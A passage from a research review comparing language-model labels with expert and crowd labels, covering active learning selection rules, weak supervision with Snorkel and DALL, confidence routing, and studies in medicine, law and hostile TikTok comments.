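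Reasoning made little difference. When Tseng and colleagues asked the four ordinary models to think step by step, average accuracy fell slightly for each of them. The reasoning models scored about five points higher than the best ordinary model on the financial relationships and the Covid-19 abstracts, but 200 examples are too few to rule out chance. Tseng and colleagues also don't report a score for an individual expert, and since experts disagree with each other, we can't tell how far 73% falls short of what one expert would achieve.

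Several medical studies from 2026 compare language models with medical experts on the same task. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine models mark answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Hier and colleagues scored a senior neurologist and a pre-medical student alongside GPT-5.2. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and eleven models sorted 30 patient descriptions into three classes of heart risk. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, asked five emergency physicians and six models to review 288 emergency visits for a missed chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis.

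| Task | Measure | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking exam answers | Kappa with physicians' majority view | 0.709 | 0.327 to 0.694 |
| Symptoms in notes | F1 | 0.830 (neurologist), 0.782 (student) | 0.690 (Llama 3.1 8B), 0.801 (GPT-5.2) |
| Heart risk | Weighted kappa with agreed answers | 0.52 | Five of eleven at 0.52 or above |
| Missed diagnoses | Gwet's AC1 with individual physicians | 0.78 | 0.31 to 0.75 |

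(Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but is less sensitive to one answer being rare.)

On these numbers, the best models are close to the experts, and some of the remaining gap may not be real. The neurologist in Hier and colleagues' study also settled disagreements over the reference answers, which probably raised the neurologist's own score. When the researchers rechecked the 83 symptoms that GPT-5.2 had apparently marked by mistake, they judged that 45 were probably in the notes. The exam-marking task, however, was easier than it sounds, because the physicians and models were all given a reference answer.

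The study of missed diagnoses shows that agreement with experts can be misleading. GPT-5 mini had the highest agreement with the physicians, at 0.75, yet it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses. Its agreement was high largely because most visits had no missed diagnosis and it usually answered "no". Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest agreement, at 0.31, and found 28 of the 39, but it also raised 103 false alarms. A student model trained on GPT-5 mini's labels would be given few examples of missed diagnoses, and most of the positive examples from Claude Sonnet 4 would be wrong.

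Results in law vary just as widely. For *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of US court opinions, a language model labelled sentences by their part in the legal argument. Human annotators agreed with its labels 89.2% of the time on average, and with each other 87.3% of the time. In Tseng and colleagues' study, no model working alone got more than 47.5% right on a task that sounds much like this one, labelling the function of passages in court decisions. The two studies used different models and categories, so a project can't assume that either figure will hold for its own documents.

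### Missing knowledge

A model may lack the expert's knowledge. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared lawyers' and language models' judgments of whether legal reasoning had dealt with the right issues. The lawyers and the leading commercial models agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers because it treated similar but legally distinct concepts as equivalent.

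Models also do worse on questions that experts find hard. When Philipp and colleagues tested five language models on the exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 75.9% of those that physicians rated easiest but only 47.3% of the hardest. This gives some support to the idea that models fail where good labels matter most. However, a selection rule picks examples that are hard for the student model, and these may be easy for a doctor.

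Physicians were also much more willing to admit that they didn't know. They could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise, and their median rate of declining rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option and never used it in 19,000 judgments each. When a labeller declines an example in an active learning loop, it can go to a more specialised expert instead of entering the training set with a confident guess as its label.

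### Unwritten conventions

A model can also analyse the subject correctly and still use the labels differently from how their designers intended. The African grammar study separates errors in grammar from errors in labelling unusually well, because each word has both a position in the sentence's structure and a name for its relationship. For possessives, Gemini 3.1 Pro without examples linked the word to the right place 65% of the time but never used the linguists' name for the relationship, usually giving a broader one instead. For strings of auxiliary verbs, it found the right link only 39% of the time, so it apparently got the grammar itself wrong.

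Five example sentences raised GPT-5.2's score from 16.5% to 52.5%. Five sentences are too few to teach a language, so most of that gain probably came from learning the labelling conventions. But five sentences can't illustrate every rule, and Gemini's score on possessives rose only from zero to 7.5%. Training on many expert-labelled sentences raised the score of Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, from 33.9% with five examples to 58.0%, almost level with Gemini.

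*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), which uses a scheme with 113 categories, similarly reports that language models did far better after training on labelled examples than without them, though the two conditions also differed in other settings. Expert labels can therefore improve the labeller as well as the student.

If someone can state the convention in a sentence, it may be cheaper to put it in the prompt. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 labelled 24,434 chest scan reports for 18 abnormalities. On 100 reports that radiologists also labelled, its average kappa with them was 0.940, slightly better than the 0.923 of the dataset's existing labels. The answer in this task is usually in the text, and the prompt included rules for awkward cases, such as counting a "possible"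 finding as present.

The exception was lymphadenopathy, or abnormal lymph nodes, where GPT-5.4's labels and the existing ones agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.309). Some reports mentioned small lymph nodes without describing them as enlarged, and there was no clear rule for whether to label these as lymphadenopathy. When radiologists reviewed 99 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-5.4's label in 91. A large disagreement between a model and existing labels can therefore indicate that the labels need a better definition.

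In *Universal NER v2*, two of the three models marked 30% to 90% more names than people did while following the same written guidelines, possibly because the annotators shared assumptions that the guidelines left out. Better models will probably fill many gaps in knowledge, but they can't infer a rule that exists only in an organisation's habits. Someone who knows the rule has to write it down or label examples of it.

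### Disagreement among experts

Sometimes there is no single expert answer for a model to match. When eight clinicians classified heart risk, their kappas against the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, so the quality of an expert label depended heavily on which clinician supplied it. Some of the models' errors were more serious than the clinicians', however, with several outputs placing a patient two risk classes away from the right one, which no clinician did.

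*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models and people have trouble with the same questions. On the five questions where human annotators agreed with each other most, at 76% to 81%, the models agreed with them 75% to 79% of the time. On the two where the annotators agreed least, at 51% and 53%, the models agreed with them 48% and 54% of the time. A more knowledgeable model could hardly do much better on those two, because each label mostly records one person's view.

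Hate speech raises the same difficulty, and Bangla also has a shortage of training text. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, collected 5,000 comments from social media and had three graduate students choose one of six labels for each by vote. The labels overlap. For example, the students labelled a comment saying that someone should be beaten with shoes as "violence", but "harassment" or "offensive" would also have been reasonable. When the researchers removed labels one at a time, removing "offensive" improved the models' scores most.

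None of the 17 models met Hasan and colleagues' standard for a human-like annotator, which included an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and some models changed their labels when the prompt gave them a different identity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels had a 31% mismatch between prompts that said it was a journalist and prompts that said it was not. Many models also gave fluent reasons for wrong labels, so a convincing explanation was not evidence that the label was right. But the newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

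The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask more than one expert, which makes expert labels even more expensive. Google had pairs of experts rate each ad. In Marks and colleagues' study, two physicians reviewed every emergency visit, each taking a median of five minutes per case. At that pace, having two physicians label 400 cases, the number Google used for training on its easier task, would take about 67 hours of their combined time.

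## The case for labelling everything and dropping selection

Selection rules exist because labels used to be expensive. At GPT-5.2's price of about a tenth of a cent per label, a loop that selects 530 comments from a pool of 24,774 saves about $27 compared with labelling them all. In return, someone has to build the loop and retrain the student after every batch, and the selected examples may not improve it more than random ones would. Romberg and colleagues found that complicated set-up, uncertain savings and a lack of good tools still hold back active learning, as a similar survey had found more than 15 years earlier. If labels are nearly free, it may be simpler to label the whole pool and rely on volume.

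### Seven ways to label TikTok comments

Hakimi and colleagues tested this idea on their German TikTok comments. They began with 277,902 comments and used Llama 3.3 70B to discard those that did not seem to be about immigration, which left 25,974. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these, of which 1,200 became the gold set and 3,800 were available for training.

The researchers then trained students in seven conditions. Three used human labels: 530 selected by active learning, 530 chosen at random, or all 3,800. The other four used model labels: three matching the human-label conditions, and one with a label for every comment in the filtered pool outside the gold set, 24,774 in all. They ran the model-label conditions with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, and repeated every condition with four student models and ten random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. The table gives the average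 macro-F1 for each student model. Its active-learning results use the maximum-entropy selection rule.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, selected | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 530 GPT-5.2, random | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
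| 530 GPT-5.2, selected | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | about $11 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | about $73 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

(The Qwen3.5 costs assume rented processors.)

With GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, three of the four student models scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than with 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. They also scored 4.8 to 6.8 points higher than with 530 selected human labels, which cost more than the whole GPT-5.2 run. Using more labels helped most with the weaker labeller, Qwen3.5. With 3,800 labels, all four student models scored lower using Qwen3.5's labels than using human ones, by up to 3.3 points. Labelling the whole pool with Qwen3.5 roughly closed that gap.

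Human labels gave better results on german-bert, 0.740 to 0.718. Oddly, this student model did worse with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than with 3,800. A single failed training run may be responsible. Across all four student models and ten seeds, scores with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for Qwen3.5 labels. A student that answered "not hostile" to everything would score about 0.44 on this test, and one such run among the 40 would produce almost exactly that standard deviation. If it was a german-bert run, the other nine averaged about 0.75, slightly above the 0.740 from human labels. This is a guess from the summary figures, but it is a reason not to give the german-bert exception much weight.

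Hakimi and colleagues' estimate of what the human training labels cost is probably too high. They divided the study's total of $416 by its 5,000 comments, but each gold comment received three or six labels and each training comment only one. Dividing by the number of labels instead, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194 and the 530 selected ones about $27. The whole GPT-5.2 run is then about seven times cheaper than the human training set, rather than eleven. The gold set cost about $222 by the same count, so a project that replaced all its human training labels would still spend more than half of the $416.

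Majority votes can hide real disagreement about what counts as hostile, so the researchers also scored the students against probabilities instead of yes-or-no gold labels. One version used the share of workers who voted "hostile", pulled slightly towards one half. The other used the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how reliable each worker is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In both, GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool gave better results on the same three student models and worse results on german-bert.

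### Selected against random comments

Hakimi and colleagues tried maximum entropy and three other selection rules. BALD runs the student ten times with parts of its network randomly switched off, and picks comments for which the runs give confident but conflicting predictions. Core-Set picks comments unlike any already labelled, without using the student's predictions. BADGE picks comments that would change the student a lot, and in different ways from one another.

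None of the selection methods reliably beat random choice. Maximum entropy came closest. Averaged over all rounds, it had the highest or joint highest score in ten of the twelve combinations of student model and labeller, but its average lead over random choice was only about one point. Core-Set did worse than random choice in all twelve.

Selection helped a little more when people did the labelling. After the final round, students trained on human labels selected by entropy scored 1.6 points higher than students trained on random human labels, averaged over the four student models. With GPT-5.2's labels, the lead was 0.2 points. Getting more labels from GPT-5.2 helped much more than selection did. Going from 530 selected labels to 24,774 raised the average score by 4.4 points and cost about $27.

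### Why two questions worked better than one

Labelling more comments only helps if the labels are good enough, and here their quality depended on the prompt. GPT-5.2 agreed with the gold label on 77.3% of comments when it answered a single question about hostility. It agreed on 84.4% with the two-question prompt, which asks separately whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it is hostile. Nearly all the extra errors under the single question were false positives.

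Hakimi and colleagues think the single question let the model take a shortcut, labelling a comment hostile whenever words associated with immigration appeared alongside an angry tone. Two questions force it to consider the target of the anger separately. They grouped the comments by topic, and those about welfare and economic competition fit this explanation well. People marked 33% of these comments as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 62% with one question and 34% with two.

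However, the definition of hostility changed along with the number of questions. The one-question prompt defined opposition to immigration *policies* as hostile, which gave some grounds for flagging people who were criticising the government. A fair test of splitting the question would keep the definition the same.

A model can also label comments hostile about as often as people do and still disagree with them about which comments are hostile. On 38 comments about Islam, the two-question prompt lowered GPT-5.2's rate of hostile labels from 87% to 63%, close to the human rate of 66%, but its agreement with people on individual comments fell from 68% to 50%.

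The better prompt mattered most when there were few labels. With 3,800 labels, it raised the students' macro-F1 by about two to five points. With 24,774, the two prompts' scores were within about two points of each other, and german-bert did better with the single question. More labels can apparently offset some of the damage from a poor prompt.

### Errors that more labels leave in place

Labelling more comments is unlikely to correct the models' errors on border control. People marked 33% of the 51 labelled comments on this topic as hostile, while GPT-5.2 marked 82% and Qwen3.5 marked 88%. Changing the prompt or switching off Qwen3.5's reasoning did not close the gap. Hakimi and colleagues attribute it to the same shortcut, because border vocabulary tends to occur in angry comments, whatever the anger is about. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged under the one-question prompt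 were attacks on politicians, for instance over who had caused the events of 2015.

The guidelines may be partly to blame, because they list demands for stricter borders among the signs of hostility. A model that flags such a demand may be following its instructions more literally than the crowd workers did. The workers also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict on the 13 border-control comments in the gold set.

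The students learned the same tendency. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set, but their share of the false alarms was 5.1 times as large for students trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool, 4.1 times for those trained on Qwen3.5's labels and 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. The test set had only about 11 such comments, so leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004. A project that checked only the overall score would therefore miss a problem that a moderator on a page about border policy would see constantly.

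The students trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more often confident when wrong than those trained on human labels, and Qwen3.5's students were worse still. Qwen3.5's students had more than 90% confidence in 21–39% of their errors, compared with at most 14% for students trained on human labels. Switching off Qwen3.5's reasoning lowered the range only to 16–35%.

One likely reason is that a language model labels more consistently than a group of people. Six workers split the labelling of the human training set and applied different standards. On welfare comments, the strictest marked 65% as hostile and the most lenient 18%. A student learns to be unsure about similar comments when their labels conflict, but it learns a mistake as a rule when the labels repeat it every time. Comparing the confidence of a student trained on 3,800 human labels with that of one trained on 3,800 model labels would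 help separate the effect of consistency from that of the larger number of model labels.

### How much selection had already happened

Llama discarded 91% of the comments before labelling began, so "label everything" is a slightly misleading description of this experiment. Labelling all 277,902 comments at GPT-5.2's rate would have cost about $300, roughly the researchers' own figure for the 3,800 human labels. The filter, a crude form of selection, saved most of that money and cost about $6.

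The filter also made it much easier to find hostile comments by random sampling. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 hostile comments in the filtered pool, equal to about 2% of the original collection. A random sample of 530 from the unfiltered comments would have contained about 11 hostile ones. A random 530 from the 3,800 comments available to the active learning loop contained around 120. That pool had an even higher share of hostile comments than the filtered one, because Hakimi and colleagues had oversampled comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile under the one-question prompt. They accept that selection might do better in an unfiltered pool.

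The gold set came from the same enriched sample, so a language model helped choose the comments used to test its own labels. But the crowd labelled those comments afresh and disagreed with about half of the hostile labels produced by the one-question prompt, which makes it less likely that the test simply favours GPT-5.2.

Trained experts might have distinguished hostility from policy criticism more consistently than single crowd workers did, so beating the crowd workers doesn't show that a model can beat experts. The experiment also covers only one yes-or-no task in one language, and its test comments come from the same period and accounts as its training comments.

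### The Federal Reserve's accept-reject rule

*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the US Federal Reserve, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about selection. It reports that its selection rule needed up to 80% fewer model labels than random choice. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as the labeller and ran it on their own machine. One task was to sort 125,179 public comments on the central bank's announcements and rules into five types of sender, such as banks or consumer groups. The other was to decide whether each of 12,288 news headlines implied rising, falling or flat GDP.

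The Federal Reserve's rule, called M-RARU, draws one example at random, asks the student for its probabilities, and accepts the example for labelling with probability

P(accept x) = 1 − max P(y | x)

where the maximum runs over the possible labels. This is the least-confidence score, used as a chance of selection instead of a ranking. If the student's top guess has a probability of 0.50, the program accepts the example half the time. If it has a probability of 0.95, the program accepts it one time in 20. Confident examples therefore still get in occasionally, which protects the loop from taking every example from one confusing corner of the pool.

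The rule also avoids scoring the whole pool. With one student, the program accepted 35.7% of its draws. At that rate it needs about 70 draws to fill a batch of 25, whereas a full ranking needs 125,179 scores. Luccioli and colleagues present this as a speed-up of 1,788 times, but it saves little time in practice because these students are so fast. Based on the paper's timings, scoring the entire pool would take about two seconds with one of the simpler students and 11 seconds with the slowest.

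The saving in labels varied widely between students. These are the results on the public comments:

| Student | Target | Labels with M-RARU | Labels with random choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 90% accuracy | 2,250 | over 6,275 | at least 64% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90% accuracy | 1,825 | over 6,275 | at least 71% |
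| Random forest | 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | over 6,275 | at least 81% |

(Balanced accuracy averages the recall of each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.)

The 80% figure in the summary comes from the best of these cases. Selection made little or no difference to the random forest's plain accuracy on the same comments. With selection, the fifth student, DistilBERT, needed only 10% to 20% fewer labels, and the researchers ran it only once. DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model, like the students in the TikTok study. The other four are older statistical methods that received a fixed numerical summary of each text.

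### Does the program request labels during selection or after it?

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the loop. In the pseudocode (Algorithm 1) and the text explaining it, the program goes through the whole pool once, collects the accepted examples, and only then asks Gemma to label them and trains the student. The introduction describes an iterative loop, and the account of the experiments describes a small labelled seed set, batches of 25, and retraining after each batch.

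The second description must be close to what the researchers did. Under Algorithm 1, a student that has seen no labels would give each of the five categories a probability of about 0.2, accept about 80% of the pool and send Gemma roughly 100,000 comments. The experiments stopped at 6,275. The label counts in the results are also all multiples of 25, as they would be if the researchers had tested the student after each batch. Anyone who built the system from Algorithm 1 would get a very large labelling bill for something close to random sampling, because an untrained student's predictions are not a useful guide to which examples are hard.

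### Reconciling the two studies

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hakimi and colleagues tested whether a student does better with the whole pool labelled. Luccioli and colleagues didn't test this. They compared selected labels with random ones, using up to about 5% of the public comments, and they wanted their students to reproduce Gemma's labels rather than human ones. Their results show that a student can learn to imitate Gemma from fewer examples when they are selected, but not whether Gemma's labels were correct.

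The sums are also small. For the random forest, selection saved at least 5,075 labels, which would cost about $5.50 at GPT-5.2's price for TikTok comments. Labelling the entire pool would cost about $135. Longer texts would cost more, but a team might still rather pay than maintain an active learning loop. If the pool contains everything the team will ever need to classify, labelling it all also means that no student model is needed.

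How much selection helped probably depended partly on the type of student. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned enough about language to do well with random examples, and that its overconfidence makes its uncertainty a poor guide to which examples to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested one selection method for training a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The method did little or no better than random choice, and the paper offers a similar explanation. But selection can still help pretrained students, since LLMaAA's BERT students gained about four points from it.

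### When selection still pays

Selection helps most when the important examples are rare and the pool is unfiltered. In Krause and Chang's study, fewer than 1% of real ads were clickbait. The training set of 400 ads included about 160 that broke the rules, and finding that many by randomly sampling real ads would have taken more than 16,000 expert labels.

In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind LLMaAA, tested selection on datasets they had deliberately made uneven. Their student was RoBERTa, another small pretrained model, trained on the datasets' own labels. In one version of a task that sorts questions by type, labelling 10% of the pool gave a balanced accuracy of 83.4% with random choice and 91.4% when the loop picked the examples the student was least confident about. In another version, where the rarest class made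 up about 4% of the pool, the gap was only 2.3 points, and it vanished once 20% of the pool had labels. Another selection rule, DIRECT, reached only 63.4% in the first version, 20 points below random choice, even though it was designed for uneven classes.

In the same experiments, labelling the whole pool with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave poor results. Students trained only on its labels reached 39.8% on the first version of the question task and 53.6% on film reviews, barely better than chance. GPT-4o labelled film reviews with 94.6% accuracy in Zhang and Takada's study, so the fault is probably in this labeller and the way the researchers used it. A project should still check a sample against gold labels before paying to label the whole pool.

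Very large pools need some selection even with a good labeller. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for detecting ads that are offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out" dress beside a search for a child's graduation dress. A version of Gemini labels billions of pairs of searches and ads, and a small student model is trained only on those labels. But Google handles about 100 billion pairs a day. The deployed student blocks only about one in 10,000 of those that reach it, so random samples contain very few offensive pairs.

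The team therefore starts with ads that people have labelled offensive and builds a network linking ads with similar images and landing pages. A program spreads the "offensive" label along the links, and the ads it reaches help find borderline pairs. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train Gemini, which then labelled millions more for the student. In a live test, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than an older model trained only on human labels, though another Gemini model judged which pairs were offensive. The search for rare cases was one of several changes, so its contribution is unknown. The search also differs from ordinary active learning because it relies on similarity to known cases rather than on the student's uncertainty.

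The other reason to use selection is that labelling everything would be expensive. This can happen when a large model has to read long documents, or when a modest price per label is multiplied across a huge pool, as in Steiner and Bizer's record-matching study. Most often it happens because the labeller is a person. Selection saved the random forest 5,075 labels, which would cost about $5.50 from GPT-5.2. One of the emergency physicians who took five minutes per case would need more than 420 hours to produce that many.

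## The case for combining model and human labels

A project can use a language model as a cheap, imperfect source of labels and spend its human budget on the examples that most need a better one. In the hypothetical pool of 1,000 contract clauses, the model mislabelled 49, including 40 of the 100 borderline ones. An expert who relabelled the 100 borderline clauses would correct 40 mistakes and raise accuracy from 95.1% to 99.1%, while relabelling 100 random clauses would correct only about five.

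The borderline clauses are hard to find without knowing the right answers. Researchers have tried to identify them from disagreements between several cheap label sources, the labelling model's stated confidence, the student model's uncertainty, and past cases where the labelling model and an expert gave different labels.

### Data programming

Weak supervision, which means training on labels combined from several cheap and imperfect sources, is older than labelling by language model. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed that experts write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling examples one at a time. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned the idea into a working system:

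1. Experts write labelling functions based on word patterns, databases or older classifiers. To find chemicals that cause diseases, for instance, one function checks whether the word "causes" stands between a chemical and a disease. If the chemical comes first, the function outputs "true", and if the disease comes first, "false". Otherwise it abstains.
2. Snorkel runs every function on every example.
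3. It estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree with each other.
4. It combines their votes into a probability for each label, with more weight on the accurate functions.
5. A student trains on these probabilities.

The student can learn patterns that the labelling functions don't contain. All 33 of the researchers' functions abstained on a sentence in which magnesium had caused a muscle disease, but the student still identified the link correctly.

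Step 3 needs no gold labels. In the simplest version, function i votes on an example with probability βᵢ, and its vote is right with probability αᵢ. Snorkel estimates α and β by maximizing the probability of the observed votes. This version assumes that the functions' errors are independent given the true label, so one function's mistake does not make another's more likely.

### An example with three sources

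Suppose three sources, A, B and C, each label the same 1,000 comments as hostile or harmless, and half the comments are hostile. We don't know how accurate the sources are, but we can count how often each pair agrees. A and B agree on 740 comments, A and C on 660, and B and C on 620.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, showed that three such counts are enough. First, put each source's accuracy on a scale from −1 to +1 by doubling it and subtracting one, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. Do the same with the agreement rates, which become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two scaled accuracies:

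a_A × a_B = 0.48

a_A × a_C = 0.32

a_B × a_C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a_A² = 0.64, so a_A is 0.8. It follows that a_B is 0.6 and a_C is 0.4, which means that the sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. (The equations also hold if all three numbers are negative. The method excludes this by assuming that the sources do better than chance on average.)

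The accuracies then show how far to trust each pattern of votes:

| Votes | Comments | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 | 98.8% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 230 | 93.9% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 150 | 84.0% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 110 | 50.9% |

The majority is right on 902 comments, hardly better than A's 900. The larger benefit is knowing which labels are doubtful. If a person correctly labels the 110 comments in the last row, mistakes fall from 98 to 44, whereas labelling 110 random comments would remove only about 11. At the TikTok study's prices of 8 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per model label, the model labels and the 110 human labels would together cost about $12, compared with $80 for human labels on everything.

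However, the estimates go badly wrong if the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C are two wordings of the same question to one language model. Each is right 80% of the time, and they agree on all 1,000 comments. A is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 740. The same algebra now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 74%. *Snorkel* gives a more extreme example, in which five functions always give the same label but are right only half the time, and five independent ones are right 99% of the time. A program that assumes independence rates the first five as perfect and the other five as no better than chance.

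Snorkel therefore also looks for correlated pairs of functions and corrects for the double counting. Ratner, Bach and colleagues pooled 125 functions that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in text. With the correction, the pooled functions reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions alone, though some of that gain may come from having more functions. No such correction can find a mistake that every source makes, because the sources then agree.

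### Language models as labelling functions

Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, replaced the short programs with questions to a language model. They asked about specific features of a comment, such as whether it tells the reader to do something or mentions the writer's own channel, rather than only whether it is spam. A "yes" to a feature question counts as a vote for spam and a "no" as an abstention, since many spam comments lack the feature in question.

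Asking a model questions is more flexible than writing code but less exact. A program that searched for the phrase "check out" found 45% of the spam comments on YouTube and flagged no legitimate ones. A model asked whether each comment contained "check out" found 58% of the spam, but only 76% of the comments it flagged were spam. The model also flagged comments containing phrases with a similar meaning.

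Smith and colleagues at Snorkel AI translated existing sets of functions into questions for three tasks. They combined the answers with Fu and colleagues' method and trained RoBERTa on the result. T0++ is an open model with 11 billion parameters, and Curie and Babbage are small versions of GPT-3.

| Source of the training labels | YouTube spam (accuracy) | Text-message spam (F1) | Married couples (F1) |
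|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written functions | 94.9 | 92.4 | 37.9 |
| T0++, one direct question | 58.7 | 83.2 | 41.5 |
| T0++, several questions | 92.0 | 91.8 | 62.9 |
| Curie, one direct question | 52.8 | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| Curie, several questions | 77.7 | 65.7 | 41.0 |
| Babbage, one direct question | 78.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| Babbage, several questions | 85.1 | 23.6 | 34.9 |

Asking several questions worked much better than asking one for T0++, but the results for the GPT-3 models were mixed. Shared mistakes probably explain part of the difference. On the YouTube comments, T0++'s answers to different questions varied more and shared fewer errors than Babbage's answers, which were strongly correlated. For some questions, the smaller GPT-3 models gave the same answer on every example, so those votes added no information.

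These models are several generations old. A current model would probably do far better with the direct question, so the 33-point gain on YouTube spam is a poor guide to how much splitting a task helps today. Splitting may still be useful, since GPT-5.2 did better with two questions in the TikTok study.

### Human correction in DALL

Smith and colleagues still needed an expert to think of good questions. *DALL* adds active learning to show the expert where the current rules fail and uses a language model to suggest fixes.

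Users build rules from lists of phrases rather than code. To label a text's stance towards a politician, a user might put "agree with" and "trust" in a *support* list and "not" in a *negation* list. One rule labels a *support* phrase as "favour". A longer rule, which takes priority, labels *negation* followed by *support* as "against". Once the rules have labelled the pool, the program picks examples for review:

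- the 10% on which a student trained on the current labels has the smallest gap between its two most probable answers
- the 10% on which the rules disagree most
- every example that no rule covers

For these examples, the language model proposes labels with reasons, adds phrases to the lists and drafts new rules, which the user can accept or reject. Correcting a rule can change the labels of many examples at once, so each human decision may affect more labels than it would in an ordinary active learning loop.

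In a test on 370 restaurant reviews, nine people used DALL, nine used Snorkel and nine labelled by hand. DALL's users reached about the same accuracy as the hand labellers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and were clearly more accurate than Snorkel's users. On 10,000 short texts, DALL reached 85% accuracy much faster than the alternatives. In a second experiment, six people used rules alone, six used rules with active learning, and six used the full system. Accuracy improved with each addition.

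GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a weak baseline, and part of its disadvantage on the larger dataset was the time it took to process 10,000 texts. A program can shorten that time by sending many requests at once, and labelling that many texts would cost less than $2 at the prices Pipal and colleagues paid for tweets. DALL's more lasting advantage may be that users can read its rules, correct them and reuse them on another dataset.

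### Routing by the model's confidence

A simpler way to combine the two sources is to ask the language model how sure it is and send the doubtful examples to a person. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, had GPT-3.5 give each text a label and a confidence percentage. If the confidence was above a threshold, they kept the label, and otherwise they used a human one. The student was a logistic regression that selected the examples it was least sure about. These are the labelling costs and the student's F1 when half of each dataset had labels:

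| Who labelled | Film reviews | Fake news | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | $2, 0.963 | $8, 0.904 | $4, 0.434 |
| People below 70% confidence | $442, 0.978 | $41, 0.903 | $32, 0.436 |
| People below 80% confidence | $1,152, 0.980 | $188, 0.924 | $348, 0.536 |
| People below 90% confidence | $1,874, 0.980 | $2,157, 0.987 | $1,354, 0.827 |
| People only | $2,116, 0.980 | $7,045, 0.979 | $3,725, 0.844 |

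Routing worked well when the threshold suited the task. On film reviews, a 70% threshold nearly matched the result from human labels alone, at about a fifth of the cost. On fake news, a 90% threshold did slightly better than human labels alone, at less than a third of the cost. A 90% threshold would have been wasteful on film reviews, because it improved F1 by only 0.002 over the 70% threshold and, judging by the costs, sent nearly nine in ten examples to people.

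The F1 scores may be too high. Rouzegar and Makrehchi removed low-confidence examples from both the pool and the validation set they used to track the student's progress. If the F1 scores come from that validation set, they measure performance on easier examples than the student would have to classify in practice.

### Confident mistakes

The main objection to this kind of routing is that it can't catch mistakes the model is confident about. Having people label the fake-news examples below 80% confidence raised F1 by only 0.02, because GPT-3.5 rarely gave a figure that low. Raising the threshold to 90% added another 0.06, so most of the harmful mistakes seem to have come with a stated confidence of 80% or more. On film genres, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% increased F1 from 0.536 to 0.827.

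Like GPT-3.5, newer models do not always indicate uncertainty. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the two models that had the option to decline to mark exam answers never used it.

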